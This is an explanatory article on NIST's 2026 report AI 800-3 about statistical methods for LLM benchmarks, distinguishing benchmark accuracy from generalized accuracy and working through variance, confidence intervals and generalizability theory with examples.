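# NIST's 2026 report on statistical models for AI benchmarks (NIST AI 800-3)

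## What NIST published, and how a benchmark produces a score

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). The report covers the statistics of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers and outside testers use to score AI systems. The systems considered here are large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT. Testers often publish a single figure for each model, the share of questions it got right. In the report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that this figure can stand for two different quantities and that each needs its own calculation of error. They also show how a technique well established in other fields can often measure one of the two more precisely.

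Andrew Keller, Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey, Ryan Steed, Anita Rao, Julia Sharp and Amanda Bergman wrote the report. NIST dated its publication record 17 February 2026, released a summary page on 19 February and updated that page on 18 March. In the trade press, Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, called the report guidance, which is fair as long as readers understand that following it is voluntary.

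### The two units behind the report

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that specializes in measurement. It calibrates instruments, keeps official time and sells reference materials, which are samples of known composition that laboratories use to check their equipment. Two NIST units, the Information Technology Laboratory and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), produced AI 800-3, according to NIST's summary page, *New Report*. The Information Technology Laboratory is one of the agency's established research laboratories, while CAISI is much newer and has had three names.

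The center began under the Biden administration as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had gone on under the guise of national security, and he listed the new center's tasks. CAISI was to be the AI industry's main government contact for testing and to sign voluntary agreements with developers. It was also to assess American and foreign systems and evaluate AI capabilities that might threaten national security, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It stayed inside NIST and was told to work with the Information Technology Laboratory on voluntary standards. CAISI and the laboratory released AI 800-3 eight months later.

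The center's name changed again in 2026. Its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists nearly the same tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The change almost certainly happened between 29 September and 12 October 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers agencies' websites, reports, correspondence and other non-statutory documents, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. It defines "Super Intelligence" by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so both terms cover the same systems. NIST last edited its topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after the order.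 By 12 October the center's new name had appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The wording of the new name makes it fairly safe to infer that the order caused the renaming.

The same Reuters story cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. NIST published AI 800-3 before all of this, under the name CAISI.

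### From items to an average

A benchmark consists of n items, each a single question or task, numbered by i from 1 to n. In Formal Fallacies, a task within the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, a model has to decide whether a logical statement is valid. Penguins in a Table, another task in BIG-Bench Hard, consists of word problems about small tables of data. The benchmark GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

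To run a benchmark, an evaluator first turns each item into a prompt, the text the model receives. A prompt contains the question and usually some instructions, such as to reason step by step and finish with a single letter. Some evaluators add a few solved examples. The evaluator then sends the prompt to the model, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model runs on its developer's computers and returns text to the evaluator. Keller and colleagues tested their 22 models through APIs.

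The evaluator then grades each reply. For a multiple-choice item, a short program looks for the chosen letter in the reply and compares it with the answer key. For a programming task, the evaluator runs the model's code against a set of tests. Free-form answers may need a human grader or a second language model. In the simplest case, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If the right letter appears in an unexpected place and the program fails to find it, the reply scores 0, and the final percentage then partly measures how well the model follows formatting instructions.

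One attempt by a model at one item is a trial. An evaluator may stop after a single trial per item or repeat the whole procedure, and K is the number of trials per item. If $x_{ik}$ is the score on trial $k$ of item $i$, the usual calculation averages over the trials of each item and then over the items:

$$\bar{x}_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}x_{ik},\qquad \bar{x}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar{x}_i$$

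This is ordinary textbook notation. The first quantity is the item's score, between 0 and 1, and the second is the accuracy figure reported in announcements and rankings. The accuracy figure weights hard and easy items equally.

### Why repeated trials differ

A calculator gives the same answer to the same sum every time, and a reader might expect as much of a language model. But a model of this kind writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts these scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. The standard conversion is

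$$P(j)=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_m e^{z_m/T}}$$

where $z_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $T$ is a setting known as the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in contention, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the first about 73% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to about 88%, and as the temperature approaches zero the first token wins practically every draw.

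Each token depends on the text before it, including the tokens the model has already written, so a small difference early in a reply can grow. One trial may set up an equation correctly, while another, after one unlucky draw, starts from the wrong formula and reaches a different answer several hundred tokens later. Models that write out long reasoning before answering make thousands of these draws per item.

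Setting the temperature to zero, where the provider allows it, removes the deliberate randomness but does not guarantee identical replies. Providers process requests from many customers together, in batches of varying size. Batch size can alter the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers, and because computers round at each addition, the totals may differ in their last digits. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference can change which one the model picks. An evaluator using an API cannot control the batching or the arithmetic.

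It therefore makes sense to think of a model as having a probability of answering each item correctly. That probability is practically 1 for some items and practically 0 for others. The model is inconsistent on the rest. If its probability of success on an item is 0.6, a single trial will still be scored 1 or 0, and only repeated trials can provide a good estimate of the probability.

### Variance, standard error and confidence interval

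Chance thus affects an accuracy figure, and statisticians have standard tools for estimating how much. An invented example with n = 10 items and K = 4 trials per item is small enough to work through by hand.

| Number of items | Right answers in 4 trials | Item score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.00 |

The model got 28 of 40 trials right, so its average score is 0.70, or 70%.

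Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. The calculation here starts by squaring each item's distance from the average, 0.70. The five perfect items are 0.30 away and contribute 0.09 each, and the two failures are 0.70 away and contribute 0.49 each. The squares for all ten items add up to 1.475, and dividing by 9 gives a variance of about 0.164. Textbooks divide by n − 1 instead of n because the average comes from the same ten scores, which makes the distances from it slightly too small. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, about 0.405, which is on the same scale as the scores.

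The standard deviation describes the spread of single item scores. The benchmark result is an average, which varies less because high and low scores partly cancel. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For an average of n independent scores, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of n, which is also the formula NIST gives for what it calls the simple average. Here it is 0.405 / √10, or about 0.128, which is nearly 13 percentage points.

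A confidence interval is a range computed from the estimate and its standard error by a rule that, over many repetitions of the study, would produce ranges containing the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. The common rule takes 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives 0.70 ± 0.25, or roughly 45% to 95%. With so few items, 2.26 is a more appropriate multiplier than 1.96, and it widens the interval to about 41% to 99%. The 95% describes how often the rule succeeds over many uses, not the probability that the true value lies in this particular interval.

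An interval that wide is nearly useless, and narrowing it takes more items. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, halving it takes four times as many. With 1,000 items and the same spread of scores, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points and the interval to about 2.5 points on either side of 70%.

### What NIST finds wrong, and what the report adds

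The arithmetic in the example is routine, but NIST says on its summary page that common approaches to benchmark results may rely on implicit assumptions, conflate different notions of performance, or fail to measure uncertainty accurately. When this happens, NIST says, the results are difficult or impossible to interpret or use for decisions.

All three can occur in the ten-item example. The standard error rests on the assumption that the items are independent draws from one pool. If all ten were questions about the same chemistry passage, a model that misread the passage would tend to fail them together. The true uncertainty would then be larger than the formula gives, and readers could not tell this from the published figure.

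The 70% is ambiguous too. It could describe how the model does on these ten items, or how it would do on similar questions in general. Evaluators who report "70% accuracy" seldom say which they mean, and many readers will assume the broader meaning.

The error calculation depends on that choice because a confidence interval refers to repetitions of the study, which can be defined in different ways. If each repetition uses ten new questions of the same kind, the score depends heavily on which questions are chosen, and 45% to 95% is a reasonable rough interval. If each repetition uses the same ten questions, most of that variation disappears. The model would probably still pass the five questions it always passed and fail the two it always failed, so its average would move much less and the 45% to 95% interval would be too wide. NIST found the same pattern in real results from GPQA-Diamond,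 where the simple average gave much wider intervals than a valid method did for performance on the benchmark itself.

NIST lists three contributions in the report. First, it separately defines benchmark accuracy, which is a model's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is its expected score on the wider population of similar items. Second, it reviews and extends existing ways of estimating both, and demonstrates another approach that uses generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs). GLMMs are regressions (equations fitted to data) for outcomes such as right or wrong, and they contain both fixed effects and effects that vary at random, for instance from item to item. NIST says they are established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators. Third, it explains how evaluators can use GLMMs to estimate a model's underlying capability and the difficulty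 of each question, and in many cases to quantify uncertainty more precisely. GLMMs require more assumptions about the benchmark data than plain averaging does, but they also provide some ways to check those assumptions.

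## Two questions that one accuracy figure can answer

Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, and standard notation makes both exact. Let $p_i$ be a model's chance of success on item $i$. Then

$$A_{\text{bench}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i,\qquad A_{\text{gen}}=\mathbb{E}[p_i]$$

Benchmark accuracy is the mean of a model's chances of success on the benchmark's n items. Generalized accuracy is the model's expected chance of success on a random item from the superpopulation, the larger and partly hypothetical set of items from which evaluators assume the benchmark was drawn.

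The average score $\bar{x}$ is the natural estimate of both quantities. The difference lies in the error:

$$\bar{x}-A_{\text{gen}}=\underbrace{(\bar{x}-A_{\text{bench}})}_{\text{luck in answering}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{bench}}-A_{\text{gen}})}_{\text{luck in the choice of items}}$$

Randomness in a model's answers affects both estimates, and running more trials per item reduces its effect. The choice of items adds randomness only to the estimate of generalized accuracy, and more trials don't reduce that because they reuse the same items.

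Two invented models show how much the errors can differ. Each answers 70 of 100 items correctly, with one trial per item. Model A would answer the same 70 items correctly on every run, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, with no chance error. Model B has a 0.7 chance of answering each item correctly. Its next run could easily come out at 65% or 75%, and the standard error of its benchmark accuracy is about 4.6 percentage points.

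For generalized accuracy, the standard error is about 4.6 points for both models. Model A's comes entirely from the choice of items, while Model B's comes entirely from random variation in its answers. Running ten trials per item would cut Model B's standard error to about 1.4 points but would not change Model A's. An evaluator needs repeated trials to tell the models apart, because after a single trial both have 70 correct answers and 30 incorrect ones.

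### Which measure a use calls for

Suppose a hospital orders a system that assigns billing codes to discharge letters, and the contract requires an average score of 90% on 300 specific letters. The relevant quantity is benchmark accuracy, because the hospital and the supplier have agreed on the items. An interval that allowed for other letters would be irrelevant to whether the system meets the contract. (If the contract instead specifies a single run, the observed score determines whether the system passes, and there is nothing to estimate.) Before signing, though, the hospital should want to know the generalized accuracy, because next month's letters will be different.

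Outside experts face the same choice in a testing program that NIST announced in July 2026. They can contribute their own datasets, which stay hidden from model developers, and NIST will test leading models on them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hiding the data keeps it out of the models' training, but contributors still have to decide whether to read the result as a score on that dataset or as an estimate of a model's performance on the work the dataset came from.

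A claim that a model has reached some level in "graduate-level science" needs generalized accuracy, because the phrase covers questions the model has not yet been asked. A different, equally valid set of graduate-level science questions would have given a somewhat different score. NIST notes that evaluators often want to make such broader claims and calls generalized accuracy a reasonable metric for them.

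Evaluators can adopt this reading by choosing a formula. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyze gene activity in single cells, has 394 tasks. Its developers run each model three times per task, average the three results, and treat the 394 averages as independent observations to compute a confidence interval. This calculation accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so the interval is for generalized accuracy. The developers justify this calculation by noting that the tasks use different datasets and prompts.

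Software engineers run regression tests (unrelated to statistical regression) to check that a new version of a product still does what the old one did. The items are often past failures and customer complaints. To find out whether the new version handles those items as well as the old one, the engineers need the benchmark accuracy of each version. The items are not a random sample, and an interval that treated them as one could hide a real decline on the cases the team chose to protect. If the team wants to promise that customers in general will notice no difference, it needs generalized accuracy and probably a different set of items.

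The two accuracies are equal when a benchmark contains every task of interest, such as all 40 of the standard forms an office handles. If the benchmark is instead a random sample of n items from a finite list of N, the standard adjustment in survey statistics is to multiply the variance due to the choice of items by 1 − n/N. Testing 200 forms out of 400 reduces that part of the standard error by about 29%, and testing all 400 removes it.

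### What counts as a similar item

Generalized accuracy depends on a superpopulation of questions that, in most cases, no one has seen. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, Miller (2024) asks readers to suppose that an evaluator drew the benchmark's questions at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" superpopulation. This assumption lets him treat a score as evidence about an underlying skill and apply standard sampling formulas. Truong and Koyejo make the same assumption in a Stanford textbook, *AI Measurement Science* (2025), where they describe a 200-item coding benchmark as a sample from all possible coding problems.

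But people write benchmark items, discard some and select others for a purpose. A team might draft 1,000 chemistry questions, give them to last year's best model, and keep only the 300 it got wrong. A new model might then score 55% on those 300, although it would have scored 85% on all 1,000. The usual interval for generalized accuracy, about 49% to 61%, is reasonable if "similar" questions are those that survive the team's filter, but far too low if they are the team's chemistry questions as a whole.

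Some evaluations do use random sampling. A company could draw 500 requests at random from last month's customer messages, and the superpopulation would then be a real archive. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with tests of this general type, which use held-out data drawn independently from a known source. According to the paper, benchmark results are difficult to generalize from because benchmarks cover a fixed set of tasks.

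Items can also depend on one another. In *Position* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson of MIT describe an author making an item in two stages, first picking a question and then its wording. They accept treating the questions as independent draws but reject this for the wordings, since each question usually has only one, and the same people or software wrote them all. A model that does badly on one author's style will then lose marks throughout the benchmark, and adding more items by that author will not average the effect away.

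Real results also show evidence of dependence between items. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 AI models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They fitted several statistical models of the abilities behind the scores, and under each one, some items' results remained correlated in ways the abilities did not explain. This makes it harder to count every item as independent evidence, though it does not prove that the items are a biased selection, which is a separate problem.

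### The reply from survey sampling

Survey statisticians have two standard ways to justify a statement about a population based on an imperfect sample. One relies on how the sample was drawn. If every unit on a list had a known chance of selection, weights can correct for groups that the sample over-represents. *Incorporating Sampling Weights Into The Generalizability Theory For Large-Scale Analyses* describes such weights, along with adjustments for nonresponse, and builds them into the analysis of measurement error.

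Benchmark evaluators can use part of this approach. Suppose a benchmark has 60 chemistry items and 40 physics items, and a model scores 50% on chemistry and 90% on physics. The plain average is 66%. If the evaluator wants to estimate accuracy on a domain that is half chemistry and half physics, weighting the subjects equally gives 70%. Weights can correct the mix of subjects, but they can't make up for the easy chemistry questions discarded when the benchmark was built. They also require the evaluator to know the makeup of the target population, and nobody has a list of all graduate-level science questions.

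The other justification relies on a model of how the units arise. A statistician treats even a complete population as one outcome of a random process and draws conclusions about the process. For a benchmark, the process would be its question writers following their instructions and applying their filter. Generalized accuracy is then the expected score on the next item that the process would produce. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the items were not randomly sampled, but it limits the claim to questions that this team would produce in this way. The public wants to know about science questions more broadly, and extending the claim to them requires an argument about the subject matter.

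### Generalizability theory

Educational testers faced the same problem decades earlier. In *Generalizability Theory*, part of a guide for the Council of Europe, Verhelst (2004) pointed out that traditional test theory defines measurement error in terms of repeated observations under "similar" conditions but never defines "similar" precisely. His example is a student who always takes tests in a noisy school. The noise is a constant part of the student's score if every repetition takes place there, but it is a source of error if repetitions could take place anywhere.

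Lee Cronbach and three colleagues developed generalizability theory for such cases, in articles in the 1960s and a book in 1972. The theory divides the conditions of a test into facets, such as the questions and the people who grade the answers. The tester must declare each facet either fixed or random. If the questions are fixed, every repetition of the test uses the same ones, and the student's expected result is the true score of traditional theory. If the questions are random, each repetition draws new ones from a larger set called the universe, and the expected result is the universe score. For an AI model, benchmark accuracy corresponds to the true score and generalized accuracy to the universe score. Truong and Koyejo treat the model as the student, and a repeated run or a reworded prompt as a new testing occasion.

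A teaching module by Brennan (1992), also titled *Generalizability Theory*, shows how the declaration changes the numbers. In his invented example, two investigators, Smith and Jones, assess writing with the same data, which cover three essay topics and two raters per person. Smith wants her conclusions to cover other topics, while Jones would use the same three topics every time.

| | Smith (topics random) | Jones (topics fixed) |
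|---|---|---|
| Variance between people that counts as real | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Error variance when ranking people | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Generalizability coefficient | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Error variance of a person's score level | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The generalizability coefficient is the real variance divided by the sum of the real variance and the ranking error, which gives 0.25/0.34 for Smith and 0.30/0.34 for Jones. Most of the gap comes from a term of 0.05 that measures how much people's relative standing changes from topic to topic. Smith counts this variation as error, while Jones counts it as real variance because he is measuring how good people are at these three topics. Jones's test looks more reliable although nothing about it has improved, and Brennan notes that Jones's approach allows no conclusions about other topics.

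The same distinction applies when language models act as graders. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated three models that each graded 120 pieces of student writing under four versions of the instructions. The coefficient was 0.93 when the three models represented any capable model and 0.98 when they represented only themselves. Kishore considers the higher figure legitimate only for claims about those three models, and asks researchers to state which claim they are making.

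The effect of the choice of questions has to be measured, and in school testing it can be large. Verhelst reports data on 15 reading questions from the first round of PISA, the international survey of students. In each of five countries, 50% to 61% of the variance came from particular students doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular questions. General differences between students accounted for only 13% to 22%.

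Those PISA shares should be interpreted with care because each student answered each question once. A student who fails a question may lack the knowledge or may have had a bad moment, and one answer doesn't show which. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* describes a dispute about this problem. Its authors had called the sampling of tasks the "Achilles' heel" of practical science tests, and Cronbach and other specialists replied that the effect of the task was mixed up with the effect of the occasion. AI evaluators can separate the two more easily because they can give a model the same item many times in fresh sessions, where earlier attempts don't affect its answers.

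Brennan leaves the meaning of "similar" to the investigator. One investigator may accept only college instructors with doctorates as raters, while another accepts high school teachers. Neither is wrong, but readers have to check whether the declared universe is the one they care about. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, declares its universe well. It limits both the universe and its claims to timed writing tasks of one examination's type, and adds an analysis with the tasks fixed. An AI benchmark could include a similar statement with almost no extra work.

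An analysis can treat graders, as well as items, as a random sample. When a language model grades the answers, some of the error comes from that grader's particular leniency toward one system. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that this error shrinks only with more graders, not with more items. A claim about "similar items graded by any competent grader" is therefore broader than a claim about similar items alone, and it needs a larger margin of error.

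The theory does not answer the central objection, however. Brennan and Verhelst both assume that a test's questions are a random sample from the universe. Naming a universe does not make the sample random, and the benchmark's own results cannot confirm that it is, because every item went through the same selection. The direct check is to have other people write new items to the same description and see whether models score about as well. Until someone does that, an interval for generalized accuracy is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, because it accounts for chance in which items were drawn but not for bias in the selection. It still suits a broad claim better than an interval for benchmark accuracy, which would account for neither.

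### Whether a theory of capability must come first

Jo and Wilson would begin a step earlier, by asking what the score is supposed to measure. In their view, a benchmark result is an inference about a model's capability, and an evaluator who averages the right answers implicitly adopts a theory of capability. They describe five such theories that researchers first developed for people. Under classical test theory, capability is average performance. Under item response theory (IRT), it is a hidden ability that, together with each item's difficulty, determines the chance of success. Two other theories break capability into separate skills, such as spelling or social reasoning, and the fifth also accounts for the time a test-taker needs.

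To show that the choice matters, they tested seven openly available language models on eight tasks, with several wordings of each question, and analyzed the results under four of the theories. Classical test theory and IRT mostly ranked the models in the same order, but sometimes led to different interpretations of a score. One model was equally accurate on two tasks, but its estimated ability was lower on one because that task's questions were easier. Estimates of social reasoning also rose markedly when the analysis allowed for some failures being due to a lack of world knowledge. The demonstration was small, but the agreement on rankings suggests that ignoring the theory may do little harm when ranking models, though it is riskier when judging what a model can do.

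Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators would record what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation they averaged over or held constant, and whether other theories lead to the same conclusions. Some engineers object because they use benchmarks as quick guides to progress. Jo and Wilson reply that even a rough guide involves assumptions about which variation is noise, and that recording those assumptions need not slow anyone down. Other critics care only whether a score predicts performance in real use. Jo and Wilson agree that such predictions matter, but maintain that a clear account of capability helps show what a score can predict.

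NIST asks for less than Jo and Wilson do. It holds that no single formula suits every evaluation, and that evaluators should choose a method that fits their goals and data, define the measure explicitly, and disclose the assumptions behind it. Jo and Wilson largely agree about disclosure, but they start from the nature of the ability, while NIST starts from how the result will be used.

Both of NIST's measures fall under classical test theory in Jo and Wilson's scheme, because both are averages of chances of success. Within that theory, Jo and Wilson describe capability in one place as average performance over a distribution of questions, which is NIST's generalized accuracy, and in another as average performance on a fixed set, which is NIST's benchmark accuracy. They don't distinguish the two. An evaluator could therefore write "average performance" on the first line of the Evaluation Card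 and still leave readers unsure which interval to expect.

But the demand for a theory seems too strong for benchmark accuracy. The hospital with 300 named letters can enforce its contract without any view on what ability the letters test. The demand is more reasonable for generalized accuracy, because an evaluator has to decide which features of the items matter in order to say which items are similar. Suppose a model answers a physics question correctly in one wording and fails it in another. Benchmark accuracy counts only the wording in the benchmark. To measure generalized accuracy, the evaluator has to decide whether the other wording belongs to the superpopulation, which it does if the claim is about knowledge of physics but may not if the claim is about exam questions in a particular style.

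## Estimating accuracy and its error from averages

The average score estimates both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, so after choosing which one to measure, an evaluator mainly has to find the right standard error. Keller and colleagues call methods regression-free if they work from average scores without fitting a model of how the answers arise. The formulas below are standard in sampling textbooks. Miller applied them to language models in 2024, and later papers have measured how well they work on real benchmarks.

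### How the variance splits

On a single trial of item $i$, a model scores 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. The variance of that score is $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is zero when the model always passes or always fails and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when $p_i$ is 0.5. Averaging K independent trials divides the variance by K. To average over the n items, the evaluator adds up their scores, which adds their variances, and then divides by n, which divides the variance by n²:

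$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}\mid\text{items})=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{K}=\frac{W}{nK},\qquad W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)$$

W, the within-question variance, measures how inconsistent the model is on a typical question. Because the questions stay the same in every repetition, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is the square root of W/(nK).

For generalized accuracy, each repetition also draws new items. Let B, the between-question variance, be the variance of $p_i$ across the superpopulation. The average of $p_i$ over n independently drawn items then has variance B/n. The law of total variance allows the evaluator to add this to the variance from answering:

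$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})=\frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nK}=\frac{B+W/K}{n}$$

W is now an average over the superpopulation, and the benchmark's own average is an estimate of it. More trials reduce only the part that contains W, while more items reduce both parts.

B and W add up to the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer to a randomly drawn item, which is μ(1 − μ), where μ is generalized accuracy. For a model with 75% accuracy, the total is always 0.1875. The more consistent the model is on each item, the larger B's share of the total.

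### Estimating the two parts from data

An evaluator does not know $p_i$ and has only the item scores $\bar{x}_i$. Replacing $p_i(1-p_i)$ with $\bar{x}_i(1-\bar{x}_i)$ gives a result that is too small on average, by a factor of (K − 1)/K, so the usual estimate corrects for that:

$$\hat{W}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{K}{K-1}\,\bar{x}_i(1-\bar{x}_i),\qquad \hat{B}=s^2-\frac{\hat{W}}{K}$$

Here $s^2$ is the ordinary variance of the item scores. It estimates B + W/K, where W/K is noise from answering, so estimating B alone requires subtracting W/K. The standard error of generalized accuracy depends on the whole sum, so it is $s/\sqrt{n}$, the simple-average formula applied to item scores. The standard error of benchmark accuracy is $\sqrt{\hat{W}/(nK)}$.

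In the invented ten-item test with four trials per item, where the model scored 70%, the five items the model always passed and the two it always failed add nothing to Ŵ. The two items with three right answers add 4/3 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.25 each, and the item with two right answers adds 0.33. Dividing the total by ten gives Ŵ = 0.083. The standard error for benchmark accuracy is therefore √(0.083/40), or 4.6 percentage points, compared with the 12.8 points calculated earlier for generalized accuracy.

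With one trial per item, the formula for estimating W divides by zero, and no other formula can estimate it from such data. Every item score is 0 or 1, so the data show only the share of correct answers. That share determines B + W, but not how that total splits between the two. The two invented models that each answered 70 of 100 items correctly are the extremes. Model A, which never varied, has W = 0 and B = 0.21, while Model B has W = 0.21 and B = 0.

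Two trials per item are enough to separate them. An item adds 0.5 to the sum when its two results differ and nothing when they agree, so Ŵ is half the share of items with differing results. To calculate it, the evaluator has to keep the item-level results. Some evaluators run the whole benchmark several times and use the spread of the overall scores, which gives the right answer on average but discards most of the information. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated 100 questions with five runs each and found that variance estimates from the overall scores were about 500 times as variable as estimates from item-level results.

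### A benchmark of 200 items

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, and a model has a 0.95 chance of success on 120 of them and a 0.45 chance on the other 80. Its average accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.75. The two parts of the variance are

$$W=0.6(0.95\times0.05)+0.4(0.45\times0.55)=0.1275$$

$$B=0.6(0.95-0.75)^2+0.4(0.45-0.75)^2=0.06$$

They add up to 0.1875, as they should for a model at 75%. If the superpopulation has the same mix of items, the 95% intervals extend this far on either side of the score:

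| Trials per item | Benchmark accuracy (points) | Generalized accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.9 | ±6.0 |
| 2 | ±3.5 | ±4.9 |
| 5 | ±2.2 | ±4.1 |
| 10 | ±1.6 | ±3.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±3.4 |

With one trial per item, the simple-average formula gives an interval of ±6.0 points. This is correct for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The correct interval for benchmark accuracy is ±4.9 points, but the evaluator can't calculate it without repeating some items. With ten trials per item, the valid interval for benchmark accuracy is ±1.6 points, while the simple-average formula would still give ±3.7.

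This explains NIST's results for GPQA-Diamond. Keller and colleagues call the simple-average intervals under-confident for benchmark accuracy, meaning they contain the true value more often than the stated 95%. The extra width comes from B. For generalized accuracy, the simple average is valid, and its interval narrows as more trials reduce W/K. In the example, the interval narrows from ±6.0 to ±3.7, but it cannot fall below ±3.4 unless the evaluator adds items.

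Analysts who run repeated trials may mistakenly treat all 2,000 answers as independent. That gives an interval of ±1.9 points, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and only about half the correct width for generalized accuracy. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same kind of errors in real data. They ran 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, five times per problem under each of two prompts. For the typical model, treating all the answers as independent gave an interval about half the correct width for generalized accuracy and twice the correct width for benchmark accuracy.

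NIST AI 800-3 also simulates data resembling the results of three of its models. The interval for benchmark accuracy contained the true benchmark accuracy in 91% to 95% of the simulated tests, close to its nominal 95%, but it contained the generalized accuracy in only 12% to 48%. An evaluator who uses this narrower interval to estimate generalized accuracy will therefore miss the true value more often than not.

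### When to buy trials and when to buy items

The items are fixed for benchmark accuracy, so once the evaluator has run them all, only more trials can make the estimate more precise. Quadrupling the number of trials halves the interval's width, and enough trials can make it as narrow as desired.

For generalized accuracy, more trials per item are worthwhile only while W/K is large compared with B. If suitable new items are easy to get, adding them is better than repeating existing ones. For a fixed total number of answers, one trial per item always gives the narrowest interval, because the variance equals (KB + W) divided by that total and so grows with K. With 2,000 answers, for example, running 200 items ten times each gives ±3.7 points, 1,000 items twice each gives ±2.2, and 2,000 items once each gives ±1.9.

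Good items are seldom free, though. Someone has to write them, check the answers and keep them out of training data. If an item costs $c_{\text{item}}$ to produce and an answer costs $c_{\text{trial}}$, the number of trials per item that gives the most precision for the money is

$$K^*=\sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\times\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{trial}}}}$$

In the 200-item example, W is about twice B. The best number of trials per item is then about ten if an item costs 50 times as much as an answer, and four or five if it costs ten times as much.

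On real benchmarks, W may be much smaller. Zhou and colleagues calculated that, compared with a single run, unlimited repetition could narrow an interval for generalized accuracy by 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that would gain most, against 43% in the invented example. The gains were smaller because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Adding a run was worthwhile only when a new problem took more than about 3.5 times the resources of an answer, and five runs were the best choice when it took about 88 times. They used a low temperature, 0.3, and expect repetition to help more at higher temperatures or on benchmarks with more problems of middling difficulty. Their main reason for running two or three trials is that W and B cannot be estimated otherwise.

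Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce W, because the variance may move into B, where more trials cannot remove it. Suppose the 200 items are true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the likelier answer, so it passes the 120 easier items every time and fails the other 80 every time. W falls to zero, but B rises from 0.06 to 0.24, and the interval for generalized accuracy becomes ±6.8 points however many trials the evaluator runs. The score also drops from 75% to 60%, so the evaluator is no longer measuring the same thing. For questions like these, Miller recommends using the model's probability for the correct token, where the provider reveals it. This removes the noise from sampling answers without changing the model's behavior.

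Wang found a similar shift in actual results from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, when comparing pairs of models. Most of the variation came from differences between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from inconsistent answers at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Comparing two models can justify more trials than scoring one model does, because the two tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the variation between questions cancels.

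An evaluator who estimates benchmark accuracy from only part of the benchmark has to account for the choice of items. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula that adds a term for the sampled items, with the survey adjustment for sampling from a finite list. In the 200-item example, 200 answers give ±4.9 points if the evaluator runs every item once, but ±6.0 points if a random half of the items are run twice.

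The supply of items can also run out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compares ways to divide a fixed budget among items, prompt wordings and repeats on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Items accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to add items first, then new prompt wordings once all 200 available items were in use. A plan that only added items stopped improving at that point.

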